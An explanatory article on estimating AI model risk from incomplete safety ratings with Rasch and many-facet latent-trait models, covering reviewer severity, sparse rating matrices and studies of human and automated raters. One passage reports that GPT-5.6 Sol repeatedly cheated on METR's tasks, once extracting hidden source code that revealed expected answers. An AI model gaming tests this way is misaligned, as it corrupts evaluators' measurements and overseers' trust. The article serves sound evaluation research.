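# Estimating AI model risk from incomplete safety ratings without imputation

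## What do incomplete safety ratings look like, and why do averages mislead?

Safety ratings are judgements of whether an AI model's behaviour is harmful. Developers and auditors use them to decide which versions of a model are riskier. Each rater, whether a person or a program, usually sees only some of the versions, so a table with a row for every version and a column for every rater has many empty cells. Averaging the available ratings for each version can put the versions in the wrong order, because a version's average depends partly on who rated it.

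Psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, has long dealt with the same problem in exams where each examiner marks only some of the candidates. Its usual tool is the latent-trait model, which uses the pattern of ratings to estimate a quantity nobody observes directly (a candidate's ability, or here an AI model's risk). A latent-trait model can work from the existing ratings alone, without imputation (filling empty cells with predicted values before the analysis).

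No published study appears to have fitted a latent-trait model to real red-team ratings in which each reviewer saw only some versions. The evidence comes from statistical theory, simulations, assessment of human performance, and recent studies of safety benchmarks and AI judges.

### Who rates, and on what scale

Human red-teamers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and record what happens. Auditors have a wider brief, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. This is still largely a goal, since the paper finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers also sometimes review each other, as in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests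 on the other's released models.

Automated judges, which are language models or rule-based classifiers that take in a response and return a verdict, do much of the reading. One reason to use them is the volume of material. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

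The simplest rating a reviewer, human or machine, can assign is binary, either safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, also describes ordinal ratings, such as a rubric from 1 to 5, and continuous ones, such as the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Audit results can also form a table, with systems as rows, criteria as columns and a pass or fail in each cell, but the chapter notes that existing audit data are mostly qualitative and follow no common standard. The closest example it identifies is the AI Safety Index, which grades eight companies in six areas on a grade-point scale.

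### The rating matrix

Reviewers usually rate a variant, meaning one particular version of an AI model. A variant can be a checkpoint saved during training, a fine-tuned copy, or a model with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation). One product can have many variants. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) received two variants of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint and what METR calls a "railfree" version.

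A prompt is the input that a reviewer or a test sends to a variant. Red-teaming benchmarks use fixed sets of prompts. HarmBench, for instance, has 400 in seven categories of harm.

The resulting table is called the rating matrix. In Stanford AIMS Lab's version, rows are models, columns are prompts, and a cell holds a result or is empty because nobody ran that model on that prompt. This version leaves out the reviewer, which is fine if one trustworthy judge rates everything. With several reviewers, the table has a third dimension, and each cell belongs to one variant, one prompt and one reviewer. Counting the unsafe verdicts across all prompts reduces it to a two-dimensional table of variants by reviewers.

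If ten reviewers each rated twenty model variants on all 400 HarmBench prompts, they would produce 80,000 ratings. At one minute per rating, that would take more than 1,300 hours.

### Why cells are empty

Some gaps are planned. An organiser who cannot collect every rating can assign each reviewer a subset of the cases, as in a radiology experiment described in the Stanford chapter, where each radiologist read only some of 324 chest X-ray cases. Other gaps arise as a test grows. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has results for 72 models on up to 1,055 problems, but its matrix is only 88.8% full because the older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. The chapter calls this missing by design. It also warns that the pattern of gaps is informative, because the newer models have fuller rows and tend to be more capable.

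Cost and expertise also leave gaps in the ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a companion chapter on red-teaming, compares two ways to spend 50 hours. Fifty generalists can spend an hour each across many kinds of attack, or five specialists can spend ten hours each on a single kind. The generalists cover more kinds of attack, while the specialists produce attacks hard enough to distinguish two models that both resist ordinary ones. Neither plan has every tester try every kind of attack, so both leave gaps. Developers often choose something like the specialist plan. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in separate risk areas, including long-horizon autonomy, deception, laboratory biology and offensive hacking.

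Ratings can also be missing because evaluators had limited access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders commonly tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In a rating matrix, every earlier checkpoint would be an empty row.

A newer arrangement lets outsiders in earlier, but only to parts of the field. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an announcement of November 16, 2026, brought four organisations into the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

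| Assessor | What it examines |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints, to test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of the models' internals |
| METR | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including checkpoints from that run |
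| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, with access to selected public and unreleased models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how little one column can cover. Transluce's staff have six weeks with "a handful" of models, at least one of which exists only inside the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. They also may not publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. The committee can therefore see ratings for cells that are blank to everyone else.

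OpenAI and Apollo Research still disagree about the scope of the audit. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the whole scope as part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) also reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access and that Apollo could request more. OpenAI told earlier critics who called the scopes too narrow that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

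The four assessors do not share a rubric, and some of them examine training or monitoring rather than individual responses, so their findings will not form a rating matrix as they stand. Even if all four marked responses safe or unsafe, their contracts would determine which cells were filled, and the published terms do not ensure that any two assessors would rate the same variant.

A third kind of gap appears when an attempted rating fails. An automated judge may return text without a verdict, or the test itself may break down. METR ran into the second problem when it tested the capability, not the safety, of GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours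 when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

These gaps have different causes, although the cells look the same in a spreadsheet. If an organiser hands out assignments at random, a gap is unrelated to what the missing rating would have been. The cheating attempts are different because the model's own behaviour produced the gaps. An access gap could be of either kind, depending on why the developer limited access as it did. Gaps that depend on the missing rating itself can bias a latent-trait model as well as an average.

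### Three variants and two reviewers

Even gaps that seem harmless can make an average misleading. In an invented example, two reviewers use the same 100 prompts to rate three variants, A, B and C. Reviewer 1 is lenient and rates only A and B, while Reviewer 2 is strict and rates only B and C. Each cell gives the number of responses the reviewer marked unsafe.

| Variant | Reviewer 1 (lenient) | Reviewer 2 (strict) | Average |
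| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 of 100 | not rated | 30% |
| B | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 25% |
| C | not rated | 50 of 100 | 50% |

On the averages C looks riskiest by a wide margin, and A and B look much alike.

B is the only variant that both reviewers saw, and reviewer 2 found it unsafe four times as often as reviewer 1 did. The prompts were the same, so harder questions cannot explain the difference. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the difference is 30 percentage points and its standard error, with 100 responses each, is about 6. The remaining explanation is severity, a reviewer's tendency to rate the same behaviour as more unsafe than other reviewers do.

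That undermines the comparison between A and C, because only the lenient reviewer rated A and only the strict one rated C. The 20-point gap reflects differences in both risk and reviewer severity, and we can't tell from the averages how much each contributes. The comparison between A and B suffers as well. Reviewer 1 rated both and flagged A three times as often as B, yet their averages are only five points apart because B's includes ratings from a strict reviewer who didn't rate A.

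More ratings of the same kind would not fix this. If each reviewer rated 10,000 responses per variant and the rates stayed the same, the averages would be just as misleading, and their narrow error bars would make them look more trustworthy.

Severity need not mean that a reviewer has stern opinions. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the rate of unsafe verdicts that an imperfect judge will report on average:

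reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of unsafe responses, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of unsafe responses the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. Suppose two judges rate the same variant, 10% of its responses are truly unsafe, and each judge catches 90% of those. If one judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses and the other wrongly flags 30%, the first reports 13.5% of responses as unsafe and the second reports 36%.

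The counting rule can have a still larger effect. Some red-teamers send each prompt once, while others send it many times and record a success if any attempt works. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 392 attempts give about a 98% chance of at least one success. The same chapter cites Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), who sent plain harmful prompts with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. A reviewer who counts this way will look very strict beside one who sends each prompt once, but they are measuring different things. They should agree on a counting rule before anyone combines their figures in one matrix.

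### Odds and logits

Multiplying by a fixed number or adding one can't reliably correct for reviewer 2's strictness, because the result can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Reviewer 2 flags B four times as often as reviewer 1, but multiplying reviewer 1's figure for A by four gives an impossible 120%. Adding the 30-point difference instead gives more than 100% for any variant that reviewer 1 flags more than 70% of the time.

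Latent-trait models avoid this by working with odds. The odds of an unsafe rating are the probability that a response gets one divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% means odds of 1. A probability of 10% means odds of 1/9, or about 0.11, and 90% means odds of 9. Odds have no ceiling, but they still stop at zero. Taking the natural logarithm removes that limit as well, and the result is the logit:

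logit = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes about −2.20, and 90% becomes about +2.20. Adding or subtracting any amount for a reviewer's severity still gives a value that converts back to a percentage between 0% and 100%.

Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, which raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 10% to only 23%. The same extra severity, in logits, therefore changes the percentage most for variants near 50% and hardly at all for variants that almost never or almost always give an unsafe response.

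## How does a latent-trait model separate risk from reviewer severity?

A latent-trait model gives each variant a risk value and each reviewer a severity value, and treats each rating as depending on both. A reviewer's severity stays the same across variants, so when two reviewers rate the same variant, the gap between their ratings shows how much stricter one is than the other. The analyst can then adjust for that difference when a variant has only one reviewer.

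### The binary model

For verdicts of safe or unsafe, the simplest model is a sum on the logit scale:

logit P(unsafe) = θ + s

Here θ (theta) is the variant's risk parameter, and a higher value means reviewers are more likely to call its responses unsafe. The reviewer's severity is s, positive for a strict reviewer and negative for a lenient one. This is a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In a Rasch model, the log-odds of an outcome are a sum or difference of parameters, one for each element involved, such as a candidate and a question in an exam or, here, a variant and a reviewer.

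Take two variants with θ = −1 and θ = −2, a strict reviewer with s = +1 and a lenient one with s = −1. The formula gives these chances of an unsafe verdict:

| Variant | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ = −1 | 50% | 12% |
| θ = −2 | 27% | 5% |

The variants are 23 percentage points apart for the strict reviewer and only 7 apart for the lenient one. In odds, though, both reviewers find the riskier variant 2.72 times as likely to be unsafe as not, relative to the other variant. The reviewer's severity appears in both logits and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

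(θ₁ + s) − (θ₂ + s) = θ₁ − θ₂

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the same cancellation for benchmark questions, where a question's difficulty drops out of the comparison between two AI models. Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity. A variant's risk cancels in the same way when two reviewers rate it, leaving the difference in their severities.

Reviewers often use different prompts as well, so the model needs a third term:

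logit P(unsafe) = θ + s + e

The new term, e, measures how readily a prompt draws out responses that reviewers call unsafe. Without it, a red-teamer who brings unusually good jailbreaks would look like a severe reviewer, or the variants tested with them would look riskier than they are.

Published formulas often have minus signs where these have plus signs, and "severity" can mean the reverse of what it means here. In essay marking, a severe examiner gives low marks. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fits a model of this family to hate speech ratings, and its severe raters flag less. Comparing severities from two papers therefore requires checking the sign convention first.

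### What one logit means

Adding one or two logits changes the probability of an unsafe verdict as follows:

| Starting probability | One logit more | Two logits more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 45.1% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 71.1% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The top row matters most for well-defended variants. In 100 responses, a variant at 1% produces one unsafe verdict on average, and a variant one logit riskier produces fewer than three, so ordinary prompts will rarely distinguish them. Prompts with a high e move both variants towards the middle of the scale, where a one-logit difference changes the rate of unsafe verdicts by more than 20 percentage points.

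### Ratings with more than two levels

Many rubrics have several levels, such as harmless, borderline, harmful and extremely harmful. The many-facet Rasch model handles them by comparing each category with the one just below it:

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ + s + e − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that the reviewer chooses category k, and τ(k) (tau) is the threshold between categories k−1 and k. When θ + s + e equals τ(k), the right-hand side is zero and the two categories are equally likely. When the sum is greater than τ(k), category k is more likely than category k−1. With only two categories there is one threshold, and setting it to zero gives the binary formula.

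Suppose the four-level rubric has thresholds at −1.5, 0 and +1.5. The probabilities are then as follows:

| θ + s + e | Harmless | Borderline | Harmful | Extremely harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 30% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 0 | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| +1 | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% |

An analyst has to decide whether all prompts share these thresholds, as in the rating-scale model, or each prompt has its own set, as in the partial credit model. Separate sets make sense if, say, the step from borderline to harmful is small for a request for insults and large for a request for a nerve agent. But they add many parameters. A five-point rubric has four thresholds, three of them free once the analyst fixes their sum at zero. For the 400 prompts of HarmBench, the rating-scale model therefore needs three threshold values and the partial credit model needs 1,200.

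*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses shared thresholds for human and automated ratings of summaries. Studies of safety benchmarks have tended to avoid thresholds. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, keeps a binary model as its main one because every additional threshold would have to be estimated from the same small pool of AI models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) also reduced graded judgements to two values. They counted only the safest grade as safe, so a slightly careless answer and a dangerous one received the same rating. They acknowledge that this discards information about severity.

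Thresholds can also vary by reviewer. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) modelled 15 human raters' scores for AI-written summaries on a seven-point scale, giving each rater a separate set of thresholds. Widely spread thresholds indicate that a rater favours the middle of the scale, which a single severity number cannot capture. One rater favoured the middle for many of the systems that wrote the summaries.

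Sometimes the fitted thresholds come out in the wrong order. If τ(2) is lower than τ(1), category 1 is not the most likely choice at any value of θ + s + e. Sachdeva and Boudol found that when nine language models rated social media comments, the thresholds for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no overall order. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). High agreement between automated judges therefore does not show that they use a five-point rubric as five distinct levels. The usual remedy for disordered thresholds is to merge neighbouring categories.

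### Why the scale needs a fixed zero

The ratings depend only on the sum θ + s + e. If an analyst adds 1 to every variant's θ and subtracts 1 from every reviewer's s, the sums and the predicted probabilities stay the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of values. Only differences between variants, or between reviewers, are identified, meaning that the data can determine them.

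Constraints fix the zero point of the risk scale. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which ranks AI models with a Rasch model among other methods, makes the question difficulties sum to zero. When the model includes both reviewers and prompts, the analyst needs two constraints, one making the reviewer severities sum to zero and one doing the same for the prompt terms. A reviewer of average severity would then call the responses of a variant with θ = 0 unsafe half the time on a prompt of average strength.

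Other conventions would also work. Uto and Ueno (2018), in *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters*, set the first rater's severity to zero. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* centres the task difficulties and assumes that ability follows a normal distribution. Replacing "severities sum to zero" with "reviewer 1 has severity zero" shifts every θ by the same amount, so the gaps between variants don't change.

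Under this constraint, the average reviewer is neutral by assumption, whatever the data show. If all ten members of a panel overlook the same kind of harm, their severities will still sum to zero and every variant will look safer than it is. A θ of −3 from one audit is comparable to a θ of −3 from another only if shared reviewers, variants or prompts link the two scales.

Adding more terms can make the problem worse. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to add a term for the system that produced each summary, but they could not estimate it because of identification problems, so they fitted the model separately for each system. Each fit has its own zero, so comparing the systems requires a further assumption, for example that the raters in each fit were equally strict on average.

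### What the model assumes

The model places all variants on one line from less to more risky. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that safety may not work like that, because a model can withstand direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). If one variant has that profile and another has the opposite, which of them gets the higher θ will depend on how many prompts of each kind their reviewers happened to use.

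The model also assumes local independence, meaning that once it has accounted for the variant, the reviewer and the prompt, one rating doesn't help predict another. A set of 50 prompts built on a single jailbreak template would violate this assumption. A variant that is vulnerable to the template will probably fail most of the 50, so they amount to far fewer than 50 separate tests, and the estimate of θ will look more precise than it is.

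A similar problem arises when several reviewers read the same transcript. If ten reviewers read one response, there are ten ratings but only one sample of the variant's behaviour. The standard many-facet model counts the ten ratings as independent evidence about the variant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) addresses this with a term for how each subject did on each task, shared by all raters of that performance. The precision of the estimates then depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of raters. Red-team data would need an equivalent term for each transcript.

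The model also assumes that a reviewer's severity is constant. A human red-teamer may grow more tolerant after a week of reading abuse, and an automated judge may change overnight when its vendor updates the underlying model. Severity can also depend on the subject. A biologist, for example, may be strict about pathogens but lenient about fraud. Question order can matter too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of their nine language models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful category, and for one of them the odds fell by almost half.

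### Should prompts differ in discrimination?

The formulas so far contain one more assumption, and psychometricians have argued about it for decades. They give all prompts the same discrimination, which is how sharply a prompt separates riskier variants from safer ones. The two-parameter (2PL) model lets it vary. With a term for severity added, the binary version is:

logit P(unsafe) = a × (θ + s + e)

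The multiplier a is the prompt's discrimination. Suppose a reviewer of average severity rates responses to a sharp prompt with a = 2 and a blunt one with a = 0.5, both with e = 0. A variant at θ = +1 gives an unsafe response to the sharp prompt 88% of the time and to the blunt prompt 62% of the time. For a variant at θ = −1, the rates are 12% and 38%, so which prompt is more dangerous depends on the variant. Discrimination is unrelated to how serious the harm is, and a prompt about mild insults could be sharper than one about weapons.

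Rasch theorists object to letting discrimination vary by prompt. Under the 2PL model, the gap between the two variants is four logits on the sharp prompt and one logit on the blunt one. Severity still cancels, but the size of the gap now depends on the prompt. The variants keep their order, while the unit of θ becomes item-dependent (Stanford AIMS Lab). Andrich (1998) argues that estimating discriminations destroys the invariance that measurement requires, and that the order of question difficulty can then differ between groups of people. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, compare Rasch measures to physical ones, in which an extra unit is the same amount anywhere on the scale.

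The argument is especially strong when most of the rating matrix is empty. If two variants have faced different prompts and reviewers, comparing them relies on the assumption that the choice of prompts and reviewers does not affect the comparison. That assumption is explicit in the Rasch model.

When data do not fit a Rasch model, the analyst suspects the prompt, the reviewer or the definition of the trait before the model. Sachdeva and Boudol describe poor fit as information about the instrument, not a reason to adjust the model. This approach can find faulty questions. The Stanford chapter cites Truong and colleagues (2025), who searched nine benchmarks for questions that violated what a Rasch model implies. In the best case, human experts confirmed 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions as invalid, often because of a wrong answer key or a grading bug. A 2PL model could have accommodated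 such questions by giving them a low discrimination, without exposing them as misfits.

Users of the 2PL model reply that prompts do differ in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination varies by roughly a factor of ten within each of eight safety benchmarks, and that statistical tests reject equal discrimination on all eight. Spagliardi and colleagues found a standard deviation between 46% and 97% of the mean on six benchmarks. Removing prompts until the rest discriminate equally would discard information about which prompts work best. On this view, a scale that fits the data is good enough for ranking variants.

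In *Controversy and the Rasch model*, Andrich suggests that the two camps hold incompatible paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense, which would explain why evidence has not settled the dispute. One camp asks whether the data meet the requirements of measurement, while the other asks whether the model describes the data.

For a complete matrix, the choice between the Rasch and 2PL models may hardly affect the ranking. When all variants face the same prompts and reviewers, the Rasch model ranks them by their number of unsafe verdicts, because θ enters the probability of a set of ratings only through that total. The 2PL model weights verdicts by discrimination, so failures on high-discrimination prompts count for more. Spagliardi and colleagues still found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between their 2PL ranking and the raw-score ranking on every benchmark, but their matrices had no gaps. With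 gaps, some variants may be rated mostly on high-discrimination prompts and others mostly on low-discrimination ones, and the weights could matter more.

AI evaluators can also test the Rasch assumption in a way that exam boards cannot, by repeating each prompt many times. A person who sees the same question 50 times will remember it, but a language model without memory can answer it afresh each time. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that evaluators can therefore estimate each probability directly. They could then convert the estimates to logits and check whether the gap between two variants is the same on every prompt, within sampling error. If it is, the Rasch assumption holds for those prompts and variants, although this would not prove that the scale measures safety.

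### What each choice costs when ratings are few

A prompt's discrimination is hard to estimate from a small number of variants. In *Estimability before accuracy*, a simulation of classroom tests, the typical error in a discrimination with complete data was 0.36 for 200 students and 1.29 for 40, although no true value was much above 2. When some answers were missing and the analysis used only the rest, the error at 40 students rose to 2.34, and about half as many runs produced a usable solution. A red-teaming exercise with 20 variants would have an even smaller sample.

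*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) ran into the same trouble with real AI models, with results for only 15 of them. Its 2PL fit failed to converge even with a penalty on extreme discriminations, and its estimates of the models' abilities ranged from −15.9 to +11.1. The version with equal discriminations converged and ranked the models in the same order as their scores.

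Using more models improves the discrimination estimates, up to a point. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) split 102 AI models into two random halves and estimated the discriminations of mathematics questions in each. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.614. The paper calls this strong agreement, but it leaves considerable doubt about which questions discriminate best. Spagliardi and colleagues add that the values are specific to the pool of models that produced them, so reusing discriminations from an earlier benchmark study is risky too.

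Assuming equal discrimination biases the estimates if the assumption is badly wrong. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* explains that the Rasch model gives more precise question difficulties in small samples, but that unequal discriminations may distort the estimated mean and spread of the trait. Uto and Ueno simulated unequal discrimination with 100 examinees, five tasks and five raters. They made most of the tasks discriminate poorly by replacing 70% of the ratings on them with random ones. On a scale where ability had a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in ability was 0.548 under the many-facet Rasch model and 0.353 under the best model with task discriminations. The test was severe and used a complete set of 2,500 ratings, so it shows how much letting discrimination vary can help when data are plentiful.

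*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* warns that the Rasch model's results can also be unstable in small samples, and that fitting the model does not by itself create a scale with equal units.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* keeps the 2PL model but adds a prior, an assumption made in advance about which discriminations are plausible, because fits without one are usually unstable with so few AI models. A tight prior around a common value makes the 2PL model behave much like a Rasch model unless the ratings provide good evidence that discriminations differ. For a sparse red-team matrix, a 2PL model with a tight prior or a plain Rasch model is easier to defend than a 2PL model with free discriminations.

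### Reviewers who are erratic or who change

Reviewers can differ in discrimination as well. A consistent reviewer gives similar ratings to similar behaviour, while an erratic one with the same average severity scatters them. Generalised many-facet models add a multiplier for each reviewer beside the one for each prompt:

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = a(prompt) × a(reviewer) × [θ + s + e − τ(k)]

The closer a reviewer's multiplier is to zero, the less their ratings depend on the variant and the less weight the model gives them. Although these models are called Rasch models, they lack the Rasch property because the gap between two variants depends on who rated them.

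A model with a consistency parameter for each rater can estimate ability much more accurately than the many-facet Rasch model. In another of Uto and Ueno's simulations, where 60% of the raters had most of their ratings replaced at random, the error in ability was 0.295 with the consistency parameter and 0.478 under the Rasch model.

Red-team data may be better suited to estimating differences in reviewer consistency than differences in prompt discrimination. Suppose ten reviewers rate twenty variants on 400 prompts and fill a tenth of the matrix, giving 8,000 ratings. That averages 800 ratings per reviewer and 20 per prompt. Letting reviewers differ in consistency adds nine free parameters, while letting prompts differ in discrimination adds 399.

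Mignemi and colleagues also let a rater be unusually harsh or lenient towards a particular subject. In safety work, this might describe an auditor who distrusts one developer's models. In their dynamic version, which accounts for the order of the ratings, the previous case can influence the next rating, so an ordinary variant might look safe to a reviewer who has just seen a very dangerous one. Discrimination can also rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire. For panels of about five raters, they recommend a separate prior for each rater's parameters, because five people are too few to estimate how raters in general vary.

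Slow changes in severity need a different extension. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives each rater a new severity in every period, such as a day, and assumes that it is close to the severity in the previous period. Another parameter for each rater measures how much their severity tends to change between periods. When only two raters marked each simulated essay, linking the periods reduced the typical error in severity from 0.401 to 0.277. The error in the examinees' ability barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.552, even though the data were simulated from the drift model. Modelling drift is therefore more useful for identifying reviewers whose severity has changed than for improving the estimates of risk.

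When an automated judge changes on a known date, the analyst can treat the old and new versions as two reviewers instead of modeling drift, provided that both have rated some of the same transcripts.

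## How much do reviewers of AI outputs differ in severity?

Correcting for severity matters only if reviewers differ enough to change a comparison, and the few studies that have measured this suggest that they do. The most and least severe members of a panel rating the same material have differed by one to almost three logits. A difference of two and a half logits raises a 10% rate of unsafe verdicts to about 57%.

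### Human safety raters

Most of the evidence about human safety raters comes from one dataset, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). To preserve disagreement about the safety of chatbots, they collected many ratings of each conversation and recorded the raters' backgrounds. Later studies most often use DICES-350, a subset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 123 raters judged every conversation, so the rating matrix has no gaps.

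Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to a small piece of this matrix in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*. They randomly selected five raters and 100 conversations, and used six questions on topics such as bias and misinformation, each answered no, unsure or yes. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits. (The paper uses the opposite sign, so its "most severe" rater is the one who found the least harm.) The estimates for the conversations ranged from −0.72 to 0.99, a span of only 1.71 logits. In this sample, the choice of rater could therefore affect a rating more than the choice of conversation. But five raters are a small sample, and another five might have differed less or more in severity.

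An earlier study by three members of that team and other colleagues used a much larger share of DICES-350, with 36,400 judgements from 104 raters and again no gaps. Both analyses draw on the same dataset, so they do not confirm each other independently. The earlier study fits a mixed-effects logistic regression, although it too uses the name many-facet Rasch modelling. The two methods are closely related, since both sum terms on the logit scale. The regression treats individual severities as draws from a common distribution, reduces each judgement to safe or unsafe, and adds terms for race, gender, topic and some of their combinations.

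Its main results compare groups of raters. Asian raters judged 39.1% of conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and all other raters combined 33.9%. The gap between Asian and white raters is about half a logit in the raw rates. The regression lets the effect of race vary by topic. It estimates the gap at 1.05 logits (standard error 0.47) for conversations about gender and sexuality, the baseline topic. The estimated gap was 0.68 logits smaller for conversations about health, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.076). Differences by age and gender were small and not statistically significant.

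*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) supports the idea that group differences are not fixed. It covers 1,340 conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people from the United States or India, and uses Bayesian multilevel models to estimate individual and group differences together. The effects of race, gender and age depended on one another and on how harmful the conversation was. Giving each demographic group a single severity value would therefore miss part of the pattern and ignore the large differences between individuals.

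The researchers also used the 36,400 judgements to simulate how reliability grows with team size. They repeatedly drew teams of three to ten raters and calculated a reliability percentage from pairwise agreement and majority votes. It averaged 62.2% for three raters, 65.8% for six, 69.0% for eight and 70.3% for ten. Only two of 12 team compositions reached the researchers' 70% target, one with eight members and one with ten.

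They recommend diverse teams of at least eight to ten raters. More diverse teams did agree better (a correlation of 0.58), but the larger teams were also more diverse, so the simulation does not cleanly separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Going from three raters to ten also more than triples the cost for a modest gain of eight percentage points. A larger team makes it less likely that one unusually strict or lenient rater decides the result, but it does not measure anyone's severity.

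### Human raters of summaries

Studies of how people rate summaries and essays show how far reviewer severity can move a ranking, and one of these studies has a sparse rating matrix like those that red-teaming produces. The results may not carry over to safety ratings, because a person who marks grammar harshly may be lenient about harm.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings from 15 raters, who scored summaries of 639 news articles on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. Many summaries had only one rater. On the 371 that had at least two, agreement was weak to moderate, with a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.31 and 0.50. Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others were mostly severe.

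On raw averages, an older model, T5, ranked first among the AI systems, and the best model trained on human feedback ranked third. After the many-facet Rasch model adjusted the scores for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The raw and adjusted scores are on different scales, so the size of the change can't be stated directly in points.

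Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems, since severe raters had scored one of the two winners. This is plausible, but they fitted each system separately, so the scales have different zeros, which could explain some of the changes in ranking. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right, because it shows that adjusting the scores can change which system wins, but not that the new winner is better.

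### Automated judges

Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models with human raters on 70 social media comments, each of which more than 200 people had already rated for hate speech. People wrote the comments, so the study doesn't cover reviews of AI outputs. The models answered the same ten questions about every comment, with almost no refusals. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, holding the comment and question parameters at values derived from the human ratings. Severities ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, where a lower number means flagging more readily. All nine models were therefore stricter about hate speech than the median person. Across a set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52).

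A judge's severity also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Severity also changed with the question format, with MiniMax M2.5 going from −0.40 when the questions came together to −1.03 when they came one at a time.

The largest measured spread comes from essay marking. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, with no marks missing. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 points below. In the many-facet Rasch model, that 219-point spread is 2.72 logits.

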